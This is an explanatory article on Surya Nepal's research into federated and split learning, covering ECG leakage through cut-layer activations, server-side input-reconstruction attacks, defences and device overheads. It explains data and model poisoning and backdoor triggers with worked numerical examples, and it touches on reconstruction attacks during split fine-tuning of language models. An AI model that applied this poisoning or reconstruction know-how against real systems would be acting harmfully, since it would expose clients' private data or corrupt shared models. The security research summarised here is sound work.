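# Surya Nepal on the evaluation and security of federated and split learning

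## How federated and split learning work, and what can go wrong

Federated learning and split learning are methods of training a neural network on data that stays with the people or organisations that hold it. These data holders are called clients, such as hospitals with patient records or people with typed messages on their phones. Clients do part of the computation on their own machines, and a central server coordinates the training.

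Surya Nepal is a Senior Principal Research Scientist at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, where he has worked since 2000. He leads its Cybersecurity and Quantum Systems group, according to his CSIRO staff profile, *Dr Surya Nepal*. In 2020, working with different teams, he co-wrote a test of what split learning reveals about heart signals (March, last of eight authors), a review of backdoor attacks (July, seventh of eight) and a comparison of federated and split learning on small devices (September, last of nine). A longer version of the comparison followed in October 2022 (last of eight). He also co-wrote papers on defences against backdoors in federated learning in 2023 and 2024, and was second of four authors on the later one.

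Federated and split learning both change the ordinary way of training a neural network. A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called weights, applies a simple function to the results and passes on the output, called its activations. The last layer's output is the prediction. A loss function measures how far the prediction is from the correct answer, called the label. The computer then works backwards through the layers to find each weight's gradient, which is the rate at which the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. Training means repeatedly moving every weight a small step against its gradient to reduce the loss. Ordinarily, all of this happens in one place, with all the data at hand.

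### Federated learning

In federated learning every client trains a complete copy of the network. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced the method at Google with phones in mind. They expected phones to take part only while charging and on an unmetered wi-fi connection, and to upload at 1 MB per second or less, so they wanted few exchanges with the server and plenty of computation between them. One round goes like this:

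1. The server picks some of the clients at random and sends each of them the current model, meaning all of its weights.
2. Each chosen client trains its copy on its own data, often for several passes.
3. The client sends the resulting weights back and keeps the data.
4. The server averages the returned models. The average is the starting model of the next round.

The average gives more influence to clients with more data:

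new model = Σ_k (s_k / s) × (client k's model)

Here s_k is the number of samples that client k holds, and s is the total across the participating clients. The server applies the rule to each weight separately. Suppose two clients hold 300 and 100 samples and return 0.2 and 0.6 for one weight. The new value is (300/400) × 0.2 + (100/400) × 0.6 = 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.3, whereas a plain average would give 0.4. Some later work, including *Adversarially Guided Stateful Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Deep Learning* (Ali, Nepal and colleagues, 2024), uses the plain average, which counts every client equally regardless of how many samples it holds.

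Federated learning is equivalent to ordinary training on everyone's pooled data if every client takes part and takes one gradient step per round, using all of its data. Each client starts from the same weights w, takes a step of size η against its own gradient g_k, and returns w − η g_k. The weighted average of the returned weights is w − η Σ_k (s_k / s) g_k, where the sum is exactly the gradient over the pooled data. Outside this special case, it is not obvious that averaging separately trained networks should produce a good one.

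Once clients take many steps between averages, the equality no longer holds, and the evidence for the method is experimental. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of small digit-recognition networks on separate sets of 600 images. Averaging two networks that had started from the same random weights gave a clearly lower loss on the full training set than either network alone, while averaging two that had started from different weights gave a bad model. In federated learning, all participants start each round from the same model. In wider tests, the extra local training cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 compared with one step per round.

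### Split learning

Split learning divides the network itself between the client, which has the first few layers, and the server, which has the rest. The client's last layer is called the cut layer. Gupta and Raskar set out the procedure at MIT in *Distributed learning of deep neural network over multiple agents* (2018). In each training step, the client runs a batch of its data through its layers and sends the cut layer's activations to the server, together with the labels. The server runs the activations through the remaining layers, computes the loss and the gradients back to the cut layer, and adjusts its own weights. It returns only the gradients at the cut layer to the client, which uses them to finish the backward pass and adjust its own weights.

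A network with two weights can illustrate the arithmetic. Suppose the client has an input of 4 and a weight of 0.5. It sends the server the activation, 2, and the label, 5. The server's weight is 3, so the prediction is 6, and with a squared loss the gradient at the output is 2 × (6 − 5) = 2. The gradient for the server's weight is 2 × 2 = 4. The server sends back the gradient at the cut, which is 2 × 3 = 6, and the client multiplies it by its input to get 24, the gradient for its own weight. With a step size of 0.001, the two weights become 2.996 and 0.476, and the prediction for the same input falls from 6 to about 5.7, closer to the label. The server has received the activation and the label but not the input or the client's weight, and any input and weight with a product of 2 would have led to the same message.

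This procedure is exact. Passing data through the client's layers and then the server's is the same calculation as passing it through the whole network, and by the chain rule of calculus, the same is true of the gradients on the way back. Gupta and Raskar conclude that split training produces the same network as training on one machine, as long as the starting weights and the order of the samples are the same.

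That guarantee depends on the clients taking turns. Before a client begins, it fetches the weights that the previous client ended with, either directly or as an encrypted file from a server, and continues from there. While it trains, the others wait. Each client does much less computation than in federated learning, however. *Split learning for health* (Vepakomma, Swedish and colleagues, 2018) reports that when 100 clients trained an image-recognition network called VGG, each had to perform 29.4 teraflops (trillions of arithmetic operations) under federated learning and 0.1548 under split learning, about 190 times less. *End-to-End Evaluation of Federated Learning and Split Learning for Internet of Things* (Gao, Kim and colleagues, 2020) also measured time, traffic, memory and power on small computers. Its follow-up, *Evaluation and Optimization of Distributed Machine Learning Techniques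 for Internet of Things* (2022), added splitfed learning, which combines the two methods and lets clients train their first layers in parallel.

In the basic procedure, the client also sends the labels to the server, and in medicine a label may be a patient's diagnosis. Vepakomma and colleagues describe a U-shaped variant that avoids sharing the labels. The client keeps the last layers as well as the first, the server returns the output of the middle layers, and the client computes the loss.

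### Imbalanced and non-IID data

Clients rarely hold similar data, and their data can differ in two ways that are easily confused. Data are imbalanced when clients hold very different amounts. For example, three clinics might have 8,000, 1,500 and 500 recorded heartbeats, with one abnormal beat in ten at each clinic. Under the averaging rule, the first clinic then determines 80% of every weight, but all three clinics train the network on the same mix of normal and abnormal beats.

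Data are non-IID when clients hold different kinds of data. (IID stands for "independent and identically distributed", which describes samples that all come from the same source.) Suppose the three clinics have 3,000 heartbeats each, but one sees only normal beats and each of the others sees only a single type of abnormality. The problem is now worse even though the amounts are equal, because the first clinic can bring its own loss close to zero with a network that labels every beat normal. McMahan and colleagues define the non-IID case as one where the loss on one client's data may be an arbitrarily bad guide to the loss on everyone's. Real clients often differ in both the amount and the kind of data they hold. It matters which difference dominates, since Gao, Kim and colleagues found that split learning did better than federated learning on imbalanced data and worse on extremely non-IID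 data.

### What the server can learn

Both methods are designed to keep raw data on the client, but what the client sends instead is still derived from that data. Confidentiality depends on how much the server can learn about the data from these messages. Researchers usually assume an honest-but-curious server, which follows the protocol exactly but studies everything it receives.

For federated learning, McMahan and colleagues point out that an update can never contain more information than the data behind it and will generally contain much less. Even so, an update can reveal a lot. In their example, a simple model takes as input counts of the words that a user has typed. The gradient is non-zero only for words that occur in the text, so a client that sends its gradient reveals exactly which words the user entered. They consider the summed gradients of a larger, denser network harder to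 attack, but not safe.

In split learning, the server receives the activations at the cut layer for every sample. Abuadbba, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Can We Use Split Learning on 1D CNN Models for Privacy Preserving Training?*, define the leak as what the server can infer about the input from these activations. Gupta and Raskar had argued that the server could infer very little, because it would need the client's weights to decode the activations. They reasoned that if the client has a fully connected layer (one in which every neuron takes in all the inputs) with N neurons, those neurons can be ordered in N! ways without changing what the layer computes, and the server would have to search through all of them. With 4,096 neurons and one guess per second, the search would take longer than the age of the universe.

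The number makes the argument look stronger than it is. The argument applies only if the client's part of the network includes a fully connected layer, but many networks begin with only convolutional layers, which slide a small filter along the input. It also assumes that the weights stay secret, but each client passes them to the next, so a single client could reveal them to the server. Most importantly, it covers only a server that has to decode the activations. If the activations already look like the input, no decoding is necessary, and the heart-signal study of March 2020 tested that possibility.

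### What a client can do to the model

A malicious client may compromise the integrity of the shared model. Both methods keep clients' training data private, which makes such attacks harder to detect. Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020) note in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* that the server cannot inspect this data, and so cannot see whether someone has tampered with it. They add that an attacker may need to control only a very small number of participants.

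A malicious client can tamper with its training data or with the update it sends to the server. In the first attack, called data poisoning, the client alters or mislabels some of its samples but otherwise follows the protocol, which is why Ali and colleagues call such clients honest-but-malicious. The second attack is called model poisoning. In the averaging example, suppose an attacker controls the smaller of the two clients and wants the new weight to be 1 instead of 0.3. The attacker's share of the average is only a quarter, but the averaging rule doesn't limit what a client can return. If the attacker returns 3.4, the average is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 3.4 = 1. An attacker can also combine the two attacks by training on poisoned data and then exaggerating the resulting update.

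The attacker's goal matters as much as the method. Conventional poisoning aims to make the model perform worse overall, so ordinary testing will usually reveal it. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. Gao, Doan and colleagues give the example of a self-driving system that normally reads stop signs correctly, but reads a stop sign with a post-it note on it as an 80 km/h speed limit. In another of their examples, a face-recognition system identifies anyone wearing black-framed glasses as an administrator.

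Attackers usually plant a backdoor by adding the trigger to a small part of the training data, typically no more than 3% according to Ali and colleagues, and relabeling those samples as the class they want. The network learns its proper task from the unaltered samples and the link between trigger and class from the altered ones. Learning one hardly interferes with learning the other because the trigger rarely or never occurs in normal data.

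Two figures describe the result of an attack. Clean data accuracy is the share of trigger-free test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of inputs carrying the trigger that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class. Ali and colleagues exclude inputs that already belong to that class, which is sensible because any that a clean model classified correctly would otherwise count as successful attacks.

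Clean data accuracy and attack success rate can both be high because one is measured on images without the trigger and the other on images with it. For example, suppose a recycling plant sorts waste by camera into five classes and has 200 test photographs of each. A clean model classifies 940 of the 1,000 photographs correctly (94%). A model with a backdoor, whose trigger is a small blue sticker and whose target class is "glass", classifies 938 correctly (93.8%). When the sticker is added to the 800 photographs that do not show glass, the backdoored model classifies 784 of them as glass, an attack success rate of 98%. A server that tests the shared model only on clean photographs would find a drop of two in a thousand, which ordinary variation between training runs could easily cause. It cannot run the test that would expose the attack unless it knows about the sticker.

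## What split learning reveals about heart signals, March 2020

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. It can show that a person has heart disease, and its shape is distinctive enough to identify them. Earlier tests of split learning had used images. In March 2020 Abuadbba and colleagues tried it on ECGs to find out whether a split network would be as accurate as an ordinary one and how much of a heartbeat would be visible in the activations the server received.

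### The network and the heartbeats

They used a one-dimensional convolutional network (1D CNN), which takes a sequence of numbers as input instead of an image. Each filter is a short row of weights. At every position along the sequence, the network multiplies the values under the filter by the weights and adds the products. A filter with the weights 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, for example, turns the sequence 0, 0, 4, 0, 0 into 1, 2, 1. The peak is lower and wider but still in the middle. The outputs of one filter form a channel.

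The heartbeats came from the MIT-BIH arrhythmia database, which holds half-hour recordings from 47 patients, with beats labelled by cardiologists. The team cut out single beats centred on their main peak and reduced each to 128 numbers. They selected 26,490 beats in five classes: 6,000 each of normal beats, left bundle branch block, right bundle branch block and premature ventricular contractions, and 2,490 premature atrial contractions. They trained on half and tested on the other half. They don't mention separating the beats by patient, so one person's beats could be in both halves, which would make the test easier than diagnosing someone new.

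The client held two or three convolutional layers with 16 filters each, and the server held two fully connected layers. The threat model assumed that all clients were trusted and that the server was honest but curious, had no access to the client's device, and did not collude with any client. The experiments used a single client because the leak comes from the activations regardless of how many clients take part.

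The split network classified 98.9% of the test beats correctly, the same as the unsplit one. When both started from the same weights, their accuracy matched throughout training, as expected from the chain rule.

### Three measures of leakage

The team's first measure was a visual comparison. They plotted the channels that the server receives and, for each of the five classes, set one beside the original heartbeat. The shapes were very similar. Gupta and Raskar's argument about reordered neurons does not apply to these convolutional layers, because each channel keeps the heartbeat's values in time order.

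The second measure, distance correlation, puts a number on the resemblance:

dCor(X, Y) = dCov(X, Y) / √(dVar(X) × dVar(Y))

X is the heartbeat and Y is a channel. The distance covariance, dCov, measures how far large gaps between pairs of values in X go with large gaps between the values at the same positions in Y. The distance variance, dVar, is the same calculation for a sequence paired with itself. The distance correlation ranges from 0, for independent sequences, to 1. If X is 0, 1, 3 and Y is 5, 3, −1, the gaps are 1, 3, 2 in X and 2, 6, 4 in Y. Each gap in Y is double the matching gap in X, so the distance correlation is 1, even though Y is a stretched, upside-down version of X.

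Abuadbba and colleagues averaged this figure over 10,000 heartbeats for each channel. The most revealing channel scored 0.89 after two layers and 0.86 after three.

Dynamic time warping, the third measure, allows for differences in timing. It tabulates the difference between every value in one sequence and every value in the other, then finds the path through the table that matches the two sequences in order with the smallest total difference. One value may match several neighbours. The sequences 0, 1, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 1, 0 differ by a total of 2 point by point, but their warping distance is 0 because warping lines up the peaks. For the closest channel, the average distance was 2.70 after two layers and 2.98 after three. Some channels in the deeper networks the team tried later had distances above 600.

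### Two remedies and their price

The third layer had helped slightly, which suggested giving the client more layers. With eight layers, the highest distance correlation was still 0.69. The extra layers mostly disguised channels that already revealed little. Warping distances grew about 84-fold for the least similar channels but only about fivefold for the most similar. Accuracy also fell, and the client had to do more computation, which split learning is meant to reduce.

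The other remedy was differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much an output can depend on its input. A randomised procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two neighbouring inputs X and X′ and any set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(X) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(X′) ∈ S]

With ε = 1, no result can be more than about 2.7 times as likely for one input as for its neighbour. With ε = 10, the factor is about 22,000, which is hardly a limit. The client gets this protection by adding random noise to its activations, and a smaller ε requires more noise. At ε = 1, the noise hid all the channels, but accuracy fell from 98.9% to about 50%, compared with 23% for a model that classified every beat as normal.

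Zhu, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Passive Inference Attacks on Split Learning via Adversarial Regularization*, explain why differential privacy reduces accuracy so much in split learning. Differential privacy usually protects one person's contribution to a statistic about many people, and a little noise is enough to hide it. In split learning, the client sends activations for each sample separately. Differential privacy requires those activations to stay almost the same whatever the sample is, which leaves the server little to learn from.

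### Does resemblance amount to reconstruction?

Abuadbba and colleagues conclude that a server could reconstruct the raw data, but they did not train a decoder to do so. The "reconstructed" heartbeats in their figure are single channels, plotted as the client sent them. This makes little difference where a channel is nearly a copy of the heartbeat, since the server can plot it too. But the experiment doesn't establish how accurately a server could recover the height of a particular wave, or whether it could identify the patient.

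The scores also lack a baseline, because the team compared each channel only with the beat it came from. Every beat was centred on its main peak, so any two beats share much of their shape, and a channel might correlate strongly with another person's heartbeat as well. Some of the 0.89 may therefore reflect the shape that heartbeats share.

A low score would not prove safety either. Suppose a client always sent its 128 values in the same scrambled order. The correlation with the original would be low, but a server that knew what heartbeats usually look like could work out the order and undo it. The measures also take one channel at a time, while the server has all 16. Khan, Nguyen and Michalas (2023) rebuilt a simpler version of the network in *A More Secure Split* and give the size of the original message as 512 activations per heartbeat. That is four times the number of values in the heartbeat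 itself, so the client's layers need not have discarded any information.

The server also receives the diagnosis, because the published algorithm follows the basic procedure of sharing labels with it. Here the label is the type of heartbeat, and four of the five types are abnormal. The paper does not count this as leakage because, under its threat model, only the raw signal is private. Khan and Michalas (2025) do count it as leakage in their review *Oops!... They Stole it Again*. Khan, Nguyen and Michalas used the U-shaped variant to keep labels on the client, and describe this as an important improvement on the 2020 design.

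Abuadbba and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one application with one dataset, and that they did not examine the two-dimensional networks used for images. On the first limit, Khan and colleagues saw the same close resemblance on the MIT-BIH data, and a weaker one on PTB-XL, a larger ECG database, where their small network was only 68% accurate. *Love or Hate?* (2023) reports that some channels closely matched the input on PTB-XL too.

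### Attacks that rebuild the input

Stronger evidence came from researchers who did train decoders, though on images. Pasquini, Ateniese and Bernaschi (2020), in *Unleashing the Tiger*, considered a malicious server that ignores the agreed task. It needs a public dataset of the same kind as the client's, such as other photographs of faces. The attack works like this:

1. The server uses the public data to train an encoder, which turns images into activations, and a decoder, which turns them back.
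2. It trains a third network to tell its own encoder's activations from the client's.
3. It sends the client gradients that push the client's layers towards activations the third network cannot tell apart from the encoder's.
4. Once the two kinds of activations match, the server runs the client's through its decoder.

The server recovered accurate images of handwritten digits and clothing within about 1,000 training steps, and of faces within about 3,000. A variant of the attack inferred the gender of the person in a photograph with over 90% accuracy. Moving the cut deeper into the network slowed the attack but hardly changed the final result.

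Pasquini and colleagues also tested a defence in which the client trains its layers to reduce the distance correlation between input and activations. The server could overpower this defence by multiplying its own loss by 25. It could also steer the client towards activations that had a low distance correlation but still allowed precise reconstruction of the input. This confirms that a low distance correlation does not rule out a leak, though the measure can still reveal one.

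A server that sends false gradients is not honest-but-curious, and a client might notice them. In the attack by Zhu and colleagues, the server follows the protocol while training a simulator of the client's layers on public data. A second network trains the simulator to produce activations like the client's, so a decoder trained on the simulator can also decode the client's activations. The client receives exactly what it would have received without the attack, so it has nothing to detect. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the attack reconstructed the images with a mean squared error below 0.025. In the U-shaped variant of split learning, it also inferred the withheld labels with over 98% accuracy.

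Adding client layers did not stop this attack, which still worked when the client held every convolutional layer and the server had only 650 weights. Reducing distance correlation did little better. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the strongest setting raised the reconstruction error from 0.022 to 0.043 but left the pictures recognisable, while training accuracy fell from 96% to 75%. None of these experiments used heart signals, but the attacker mainly needs similar public data, which the MIT-BIH and PTB-XL databases already provide for ECGs.

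By 2026 researchers were also using split learning to fine-tune language models, that is, to train existing models further on private text. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) lists twelve attacks that reconstruct data from activations, nine of them passive. Fine-tuning makes reconstruction easier because the server often has its own copy of the original model. According to *Privacy-Preserving Split Learning for Federated LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), the client's weights change so little during fine-tuning that the server can use this copy to predict the labels accurately and infer the input from them. Gupta and Raskar had relied on the client's weights being secret, but here the server has a nearly exact copy of them from the start.

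### Encryption and compression

Khan, Nguyen and Michalas tried to stop the leak in the ECG network with homomorphic encryption, which lets a server calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. To limit the overhead, they gave the server only one linear layer. Accuracy fell from 88.06% to 85.41% in the best case, but the traffic for one pass through the training data rose from 33 Mb to 4.49 Tb. Another setting with similar accuracy took 14 hours per pass instead of 9 seconds.

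Even then, the encryption covers only the forward pass. In the backward pass, the client sends the server unencrypted gradients for the server's outputs and weights. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the output gradient for a heartbeat is negative only at the correct class, so the server can read the label from its sign. For a single heartbeat, the gradient of each weight is a hidden activation times an output gradient, so the server can recover the activation by division. Khan and colleagues trained on four heartbeats at a time with five classes, which generally gives the server four independent equations for four unknown activations, and it can solve these. Khan and Michalas acknowledge that the server can still infer information from gradients in this kind of protocol, and cite a later protocol designed to protect the backward pass.

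A much less demanding defence is to send less data. In *LightSplit* (Cihangiroglu, Pegoraro and colleagues, 2026), the client multiplies its activations by a fixed random matrix that shrinks 4,096 numbers to between 512 and 128. The matrix roughly preserves the distances between samples, which the server needs for classification, and irreversibly discards much of the other information. Against Zhu and colleagues' attack on CIFAR-10, the structural similarity between originals and reconstructions fell by 37% to 58%. Accuracy fell by 3.2% to 6.0% on CIFAR-10 and by up to 13.7% on CIFAR-100. Adding a training term that draws samples of the same class together made the reconstructions impossible to identify by eye in some tests. The method has no formal guarantee, and a server can still learn what an average member of each class looks like. It also does not protect against label inference or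 a malicious server.

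## Federated against split learning on small devices, 2020 to 2022

The heart-signal study used a single client, so it did not show how split learning performs with many clients or how much work it leaves to their devices. In September 2020 Gao and colleagues in Australia and South Korea compared split learning with federated learning on both points. They were interested in the Internet of Things, the sensors, appliances and other networked objects that collect a lot of data but have little computing power. They measured accuracy and resource use but ran no attacks, so their results don't cover leaks or backdoors.

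### The experiments

The first dataset was the same 26,490 heartbeats in five classes, again split evenly between training and testing. The second was one-second recordings of people saying the digits zero to nine, with 11,360 for training. For both, the team used a 1D CNN with four convolutional layers and two fully connected ones. The ECG network had 68,901 weights and the speech network 522,586, since a recording contains 8,000 numbers and a heartbeat only 124. When trained with all the data in one place, the ECG network reached 97.78% accuracy and the speech network 85.29%.

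The team had first tried long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), a common choice for sequences, but found them hard to split. Ninkovic, Vukobratovic and colleagues (2024) have since overcome this in *COMSPLIT* by putting one LSTM layer on the device and the next on the server. They applied the method to water-quality readings from the Danube.

Gao and colleagues simulated between 2 and 100 clients to study learning performance. They measured overhead by training the ECG network on two to five Raspberry Pi 3s, which are cheap single-board computers, with a laptop as the server. Each Pi had 926 MB of memory and represented a household gateway that gathers readings from simpler sensors. Every overhead test ran for 100 rounds, with one pass through each client's data per round.

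### Accuracy on balanced and uneven data

When clients held equal amounts of similar data, split learning always converged in fewer rounds. Federated learning slowed as the number of clients grew and struggled with 50 or 100.

Much of this lead comes from the number of consecutive training steps in each round. The clients trained on batches of 32 heartbeats, so one pass through the 13,245 training heartbeats takes more than 400 steps. In split learning, each step starts from the weights left by the previous one, however many clients there are. In federated learning with 100 clients, each client has about 132 heartbeats and takes about five steps before the server averages the results, so the model can't move much further in a round than five steps would take it.

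Split learning was also unstable, with accuracy that jumped up and down from round to round and began to fall after a peak. On the speech data with 50 or 100 clients, its accuracy stayed clearly below that of ordinary training. These results don't contradict Gupta and Raskar's guarantee, because it requires the same starting weights and order of samples, and Gao and colleagues imposed neither condition.

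To test imbalanced data, the team drew the amount of data for each client from a normal distribution. In one test with ten clients, the smallest held 48 speech recordings and the largest 3,855. Split learning again converged in fewer rounds, while federated learning had trouble reaching the accuracy of ordinary training even when clients made several passes per round. But split learning also lost accuracy with many clients, and in one run it learned nothing for the first 50 rounds, then improved quickly.

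The ranking reversed on non-IID data. The team sorted the samples by class and gave each client only some of the classes. Federated learning became slower and more erratic as clients held fewer classes, but failed to converge only when each client had a single class. Split learning did not learn at all when clients held one to three of the five heartbeat classes, or one to four of the ten digits. Its accuracy on the ECG data stayed at about 22.65%.

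The 22.65% accuracy probably means that the model gave the same answer for every heartbeat. Four of the five classes had 6,000 beats each, so about 3,000 of each were in the test set. A model that always named the same one of those four classes would score 3,000 / 13,245, or 22.65%. Gao and colleagues liken the figure to guessing, but random guesses among five classes would be right 20% of the time.

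The authors suggest that averaging explains the difference. In federated learning, the server averages models that have each learned something about different classes. In split learning, a single model passes from client to client, and each client's training can overwrite what the model learned from the previous ones. If the last client has only normal beats, for example, the model can reduce its loss by classifying every beat as normal.

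Forgetting is a good explanation when each client has one class, but not when each has three. A model that could recognize only the last client's three classes would still classify at least 55% of the test beats correctly. One possible cause is that each client trained on its beats in sorted order, so that even a client with three classes finished with a long run of a single class. The paper does not mention shuffling. It suggests that batches of four instead of 32 might help when clients hold two to four classes, though training would take longer.

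### Time, energy and heat on the Raspberry Pi

In the tests of resource use, each Pi ran the first two convolutional layers under split learning and the whole network under federated learning. Split learning therefore needed less memory and drew less power at its peak. Under federated learning, a Pi without cooling reached 83°C, and a fan brought it down to 54°C.

Split learning nevertheless took several times longer for the same number of rounds, because the devices had to take turns. It also used more energy in total, despite the lower peak. Adding devices made federated learning faster, since each had less data to process, but made split learning slightly slower.

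Gao and colleagues used the devices' waiting time to train a second network. While one device trained its part of the ECG network, another could train its part of the second network, and then they could swap. On two devices, training both networks together took 11,704 seconds, 23% less than the 15,175 seconds it took to train them one after the other. This is useful for someone who wants two models and can combine their predictions, but it does not speed up the training of a single model.

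Moving from one convolutional layer to three on the device also increased time and energy use, but did not change traffic. The authors therefore recommend giving the client only a few layers. This advice conflicts with the goal of privacy, since extra client layers had slightly reduced the leak in the heart-signal study.

### When does split learning send less data?

The largest difference was in traffic. With five devices, each device's traffic over 100 rounds was about 28.6 MB under federated learning and 1,054 MB under split learning, about 37 times as much.

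The ECG network has 68,901 weights of 4 bytes each, so 100 copies take up 27.6 MB. This calculation is not in the paper, but it comes within about 1 MB of the published federated figure, and the difference is probably formatting added by the software. The published figure seems to count only one direction. A client both receives and returns a model in every round, which would double the total to 55.1 MB.

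Traffic in split learning depends instead on the number of samples. Each of the five devices held 13,245 / 5 = 2,649 heartbeats and processed them 100 times, so 1,054 MB is nearly 4,000 bytes per heartbeat per round, or about 1,000 numbers. If that includes both the activations and the returned gradients, the cut layer has about 500 outputs. Counting both directions for both methods would then reduce the gap from 37 times to 19 times, which is still large.

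Thapa, Chamikara and colleagues (2020), in *SplitFed*, give formulas for the traffic of one client in one round:

federated learning: 2W

split learning: 2nq + 2βW

Here W is the number of weights in the network, n is the number of samples the client holds, q is the number of outputs at the cut layer, and β is the fraction of the weights on the client's side. The term 2βW appears because each client must fetch the client-side weights before its turn and pass them on afterwards. Split learning sends less when

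nq < (1 − β)W

With 500 outputs and a very small β, federated and split learning send the same amount of data for the ECG network at 68,901 / 500, or about 138 heartbeats per client. The devices in the experiment each had 19 times as many. For split learning to send less, the same training data would have to be spread over at least 96 clients or, with five clients and the same cut layer, the network would need more than 1.3 million weights.

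These figures assume one pass through the data per round. If clients make five passes, split learning sends five times as many activations while federated learning still sends one model each way, so the break-even point falls to about 28 heartbeats per client.

### Larger networks

Gao and colleagues varied the ECG network from four to eight convolutional layers. Federated learning's resource use grew roughly in proportion, while split learning's hardly changed because the extra layers were on the server. This suggests that split learning becomes more attractive as networks grow, and the team's brief trials with two image networks partly support that.

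The trials used CIFAR-10, with 10,000 images on each of five devices. For MobileNet, which has 3.2 million weights, one round took 8 hours and 41 minutes under federated learning and about 2.5 hours under split learning. For ResNet20, which has 269,722 weights, federated learning was faster, taking 37 minutes compared with about an hour for split learning.

Split learning is faster if the computation it saves each device outweighs the time spent waiting for other devices. When five devices take turns over 2.5 hours, each has about 30 minutes, compared with 521 minutes to train all of MobileNet locally. For ResNet20, the times are 12 and 37 minutes. If each additional client brought another 10,000 images and took just as long, split learning would remain faster with up to 17 clients for MobileNet but only three for ResNet20.

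With MobileNet and 10,000 images per client, split learning would send less data than federated learning only if the cut layer had no more than about 320 outputs. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and the first two layers of an image network are unlikely to shrink it that much. So split learning probably saved hours here but sent far more data.

The authors conclude that networks with several million weights are too heavy to train on such devices with either method. At the measured speeds, 100 rounds of MobileNet would take 36 days under federated learning and about 10 under split learning. But the number of weights is a poor guide to the computation required, because a convolutional layer uses the same few weights at every position in an image. ResNet20 has only about half as many weights as the speech network, and the authors still considered it impractical.

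### Rounds, hours and bytes

Gao and colleagues recommend federated learning where traffic is the main concern. Where it is not, as with Ethernet or 5G, they recommend split learning for its accuracy and fast convergence, unless the data are extremely non-IID.

The recommendation of split learning is the weaker of the two because it rests on convergence per round. A split round took several times as long as a federated round on the Pis and generated at least 19 times as much traffic per client. The team measured accuracy against the number of rounds, and resource use over a fixed 100 rounds. They did not measure the time, energy or traffic each method needed to reach a given accuracy, which someone choosing between them would want to know.

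Most of the evidence on overhead also comes from one small network on one dataset, with at most five devices. The finding that federated learning sends less data is well supported for that case, and the formulas can be used to work out where else it holds. It is harder to generalise about which method is faster, because the result reversed between two image networks.

### Splitfed learning

When they wrote the 2020 paper, Gao and colleagues knew of no work on running split learning with several clients in parallel. Chandra Thapa and colleagues, also at CSIRO, had posted such a method, splitfed learning, that April. Thapa is a co-author of both papers, but Nepal is a co-author only of the comparison. Splitfed learning still divides the network between clients and server, but the clients no longer take turns. In each round, all clients train their own copies of the first layers at the same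 time, exchanging activations and gradients with a main server as in split learning. A separate fed server then averages the clients' layers and sends the result back to all of them.

The server's part has two versions. In the parallel version, the main server keeps a separate copy of its layers for each client and averages the copies at the end of the round. In the sequential version, it keeps one copy and updates it with one client's activations at a time, in random order.

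Thapa and colleagues found both versions of splitfed four to six times faster than split learning with several clients, and about as fast as federated learning. They ran these tests on a computing cluster with powerful graphics processors, so the speeds don't carry over to a Raspberry Pi. Splitfed sends as much data per client as split learning does.

Their accuracy results are less favourable to splitting than those of Gao and colleagues. They tested seven combinations of network and image dataset with five clients and recorded the best accuracy each method reached within 200 rounds. Federated learning came first or tied in six. With a small network on CIFAR-10, it reached 69.4%, compared with 62.7% for split learning, 62.6% for parallel splitfed and 63.8% for sequential splitfed. With a larger network, VGG16, federated learning reached about 67%, while the other methods did not converge.

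That failure is puzzling for the parallel version, which ought to learn under the same conditions as federated learning. *Convergence Analysis of Sequential Federated Learning on Heterogeneous Data* (2023) describes each client and its copy on the server as together training a complete model, much as a client does alone in federated learning. Thapa and colleagues suspect the training settings needed tuning but leave the question open. They also divided the data uniformly among the clients, so their experiments don't show whether splitfed avoids the collapse on non-IID data.

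Splitfed's privacy depends on its two servers not sharing information, because the fed server receives the clients' weights and the main server receives their activations. Thapa and colleagues also tested differential privacy on handwritten digits, adding noise to the clients' gradients with ε = 0.5. Accuracy after 50 rounds was about 78%. It fell to about 40% when they also added noise inside the client's network, again with ε = 0.5.

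### The 2022 extension

In October 2022 Gao and colleagues published a longer comparison in *IEEE Transactions on Computers*, which included splitfed on Raspberry Pis. Their results on imbalanced and non-IID data agreed with the 2020 results. They also made two improvements.

The first is a generalised form of splitfed that mixes sequential and parallel training on the server, intended for systems with many devices. With 100 clients, the parallel version of splitfed needs 100 copies of the server's layers, while the sequential version needs only one but processes the clients' activations one client at a time. A mixture could, for instance, use ten copies that each handle ten clients in turn.

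The other improvement reduces the traffic of split learning and generalised splitfed by up to four times. If the full reduction applied to the 2020 ECG test, each device would send and receive about 264 MB instead of 1,054 MB. The break-even point would rise from 138 to about 550 heartbeats per client. Federated learning would still need much less traffic with five devices, but split learning would need less from 25 clients upward, instead of from 96.

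### Later comparisons

Work from 2025 and 2026 supports the main trade-off. *Ampere* (Zhang, Wong and Varghese, 2025) starts from the same problem that Gao and colleagues measured, which is that splitting takes computation off the device but requires frequent exchanges of activations and gradients. It adds that split federated systems can lose accuracy. The survey *Unlocking distributed intelligence* (Naseh, Bozorgchenani and colleagues, 2026) still lists waiting times and communication among the drawbacks of split learning, though it also counts heavy communication as a problem for federated learning.

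Parallel training has largely removed the delay caused by clients training one at a time. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* describes several successors to the sequential method, including some that organise clients into groups. In one of them, RingSFL, the clients form a ring and each trains a number of layers suited to its computing power, so a slow device delays the others less. Gao and colleagues did not have to deal with this problem because they used identical Raspberry Pis.

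*S2FL* (2026) reports that existing split federated methods still perform poorly when clients differ in their data and devices. The 2020 warning about non-IID data therefore remains relevant, even though split networks no longer have to be trained with the sequential procedure that failed completely in those tests.

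## Poisoning and backdoors in distributed training, 2020 to 2026

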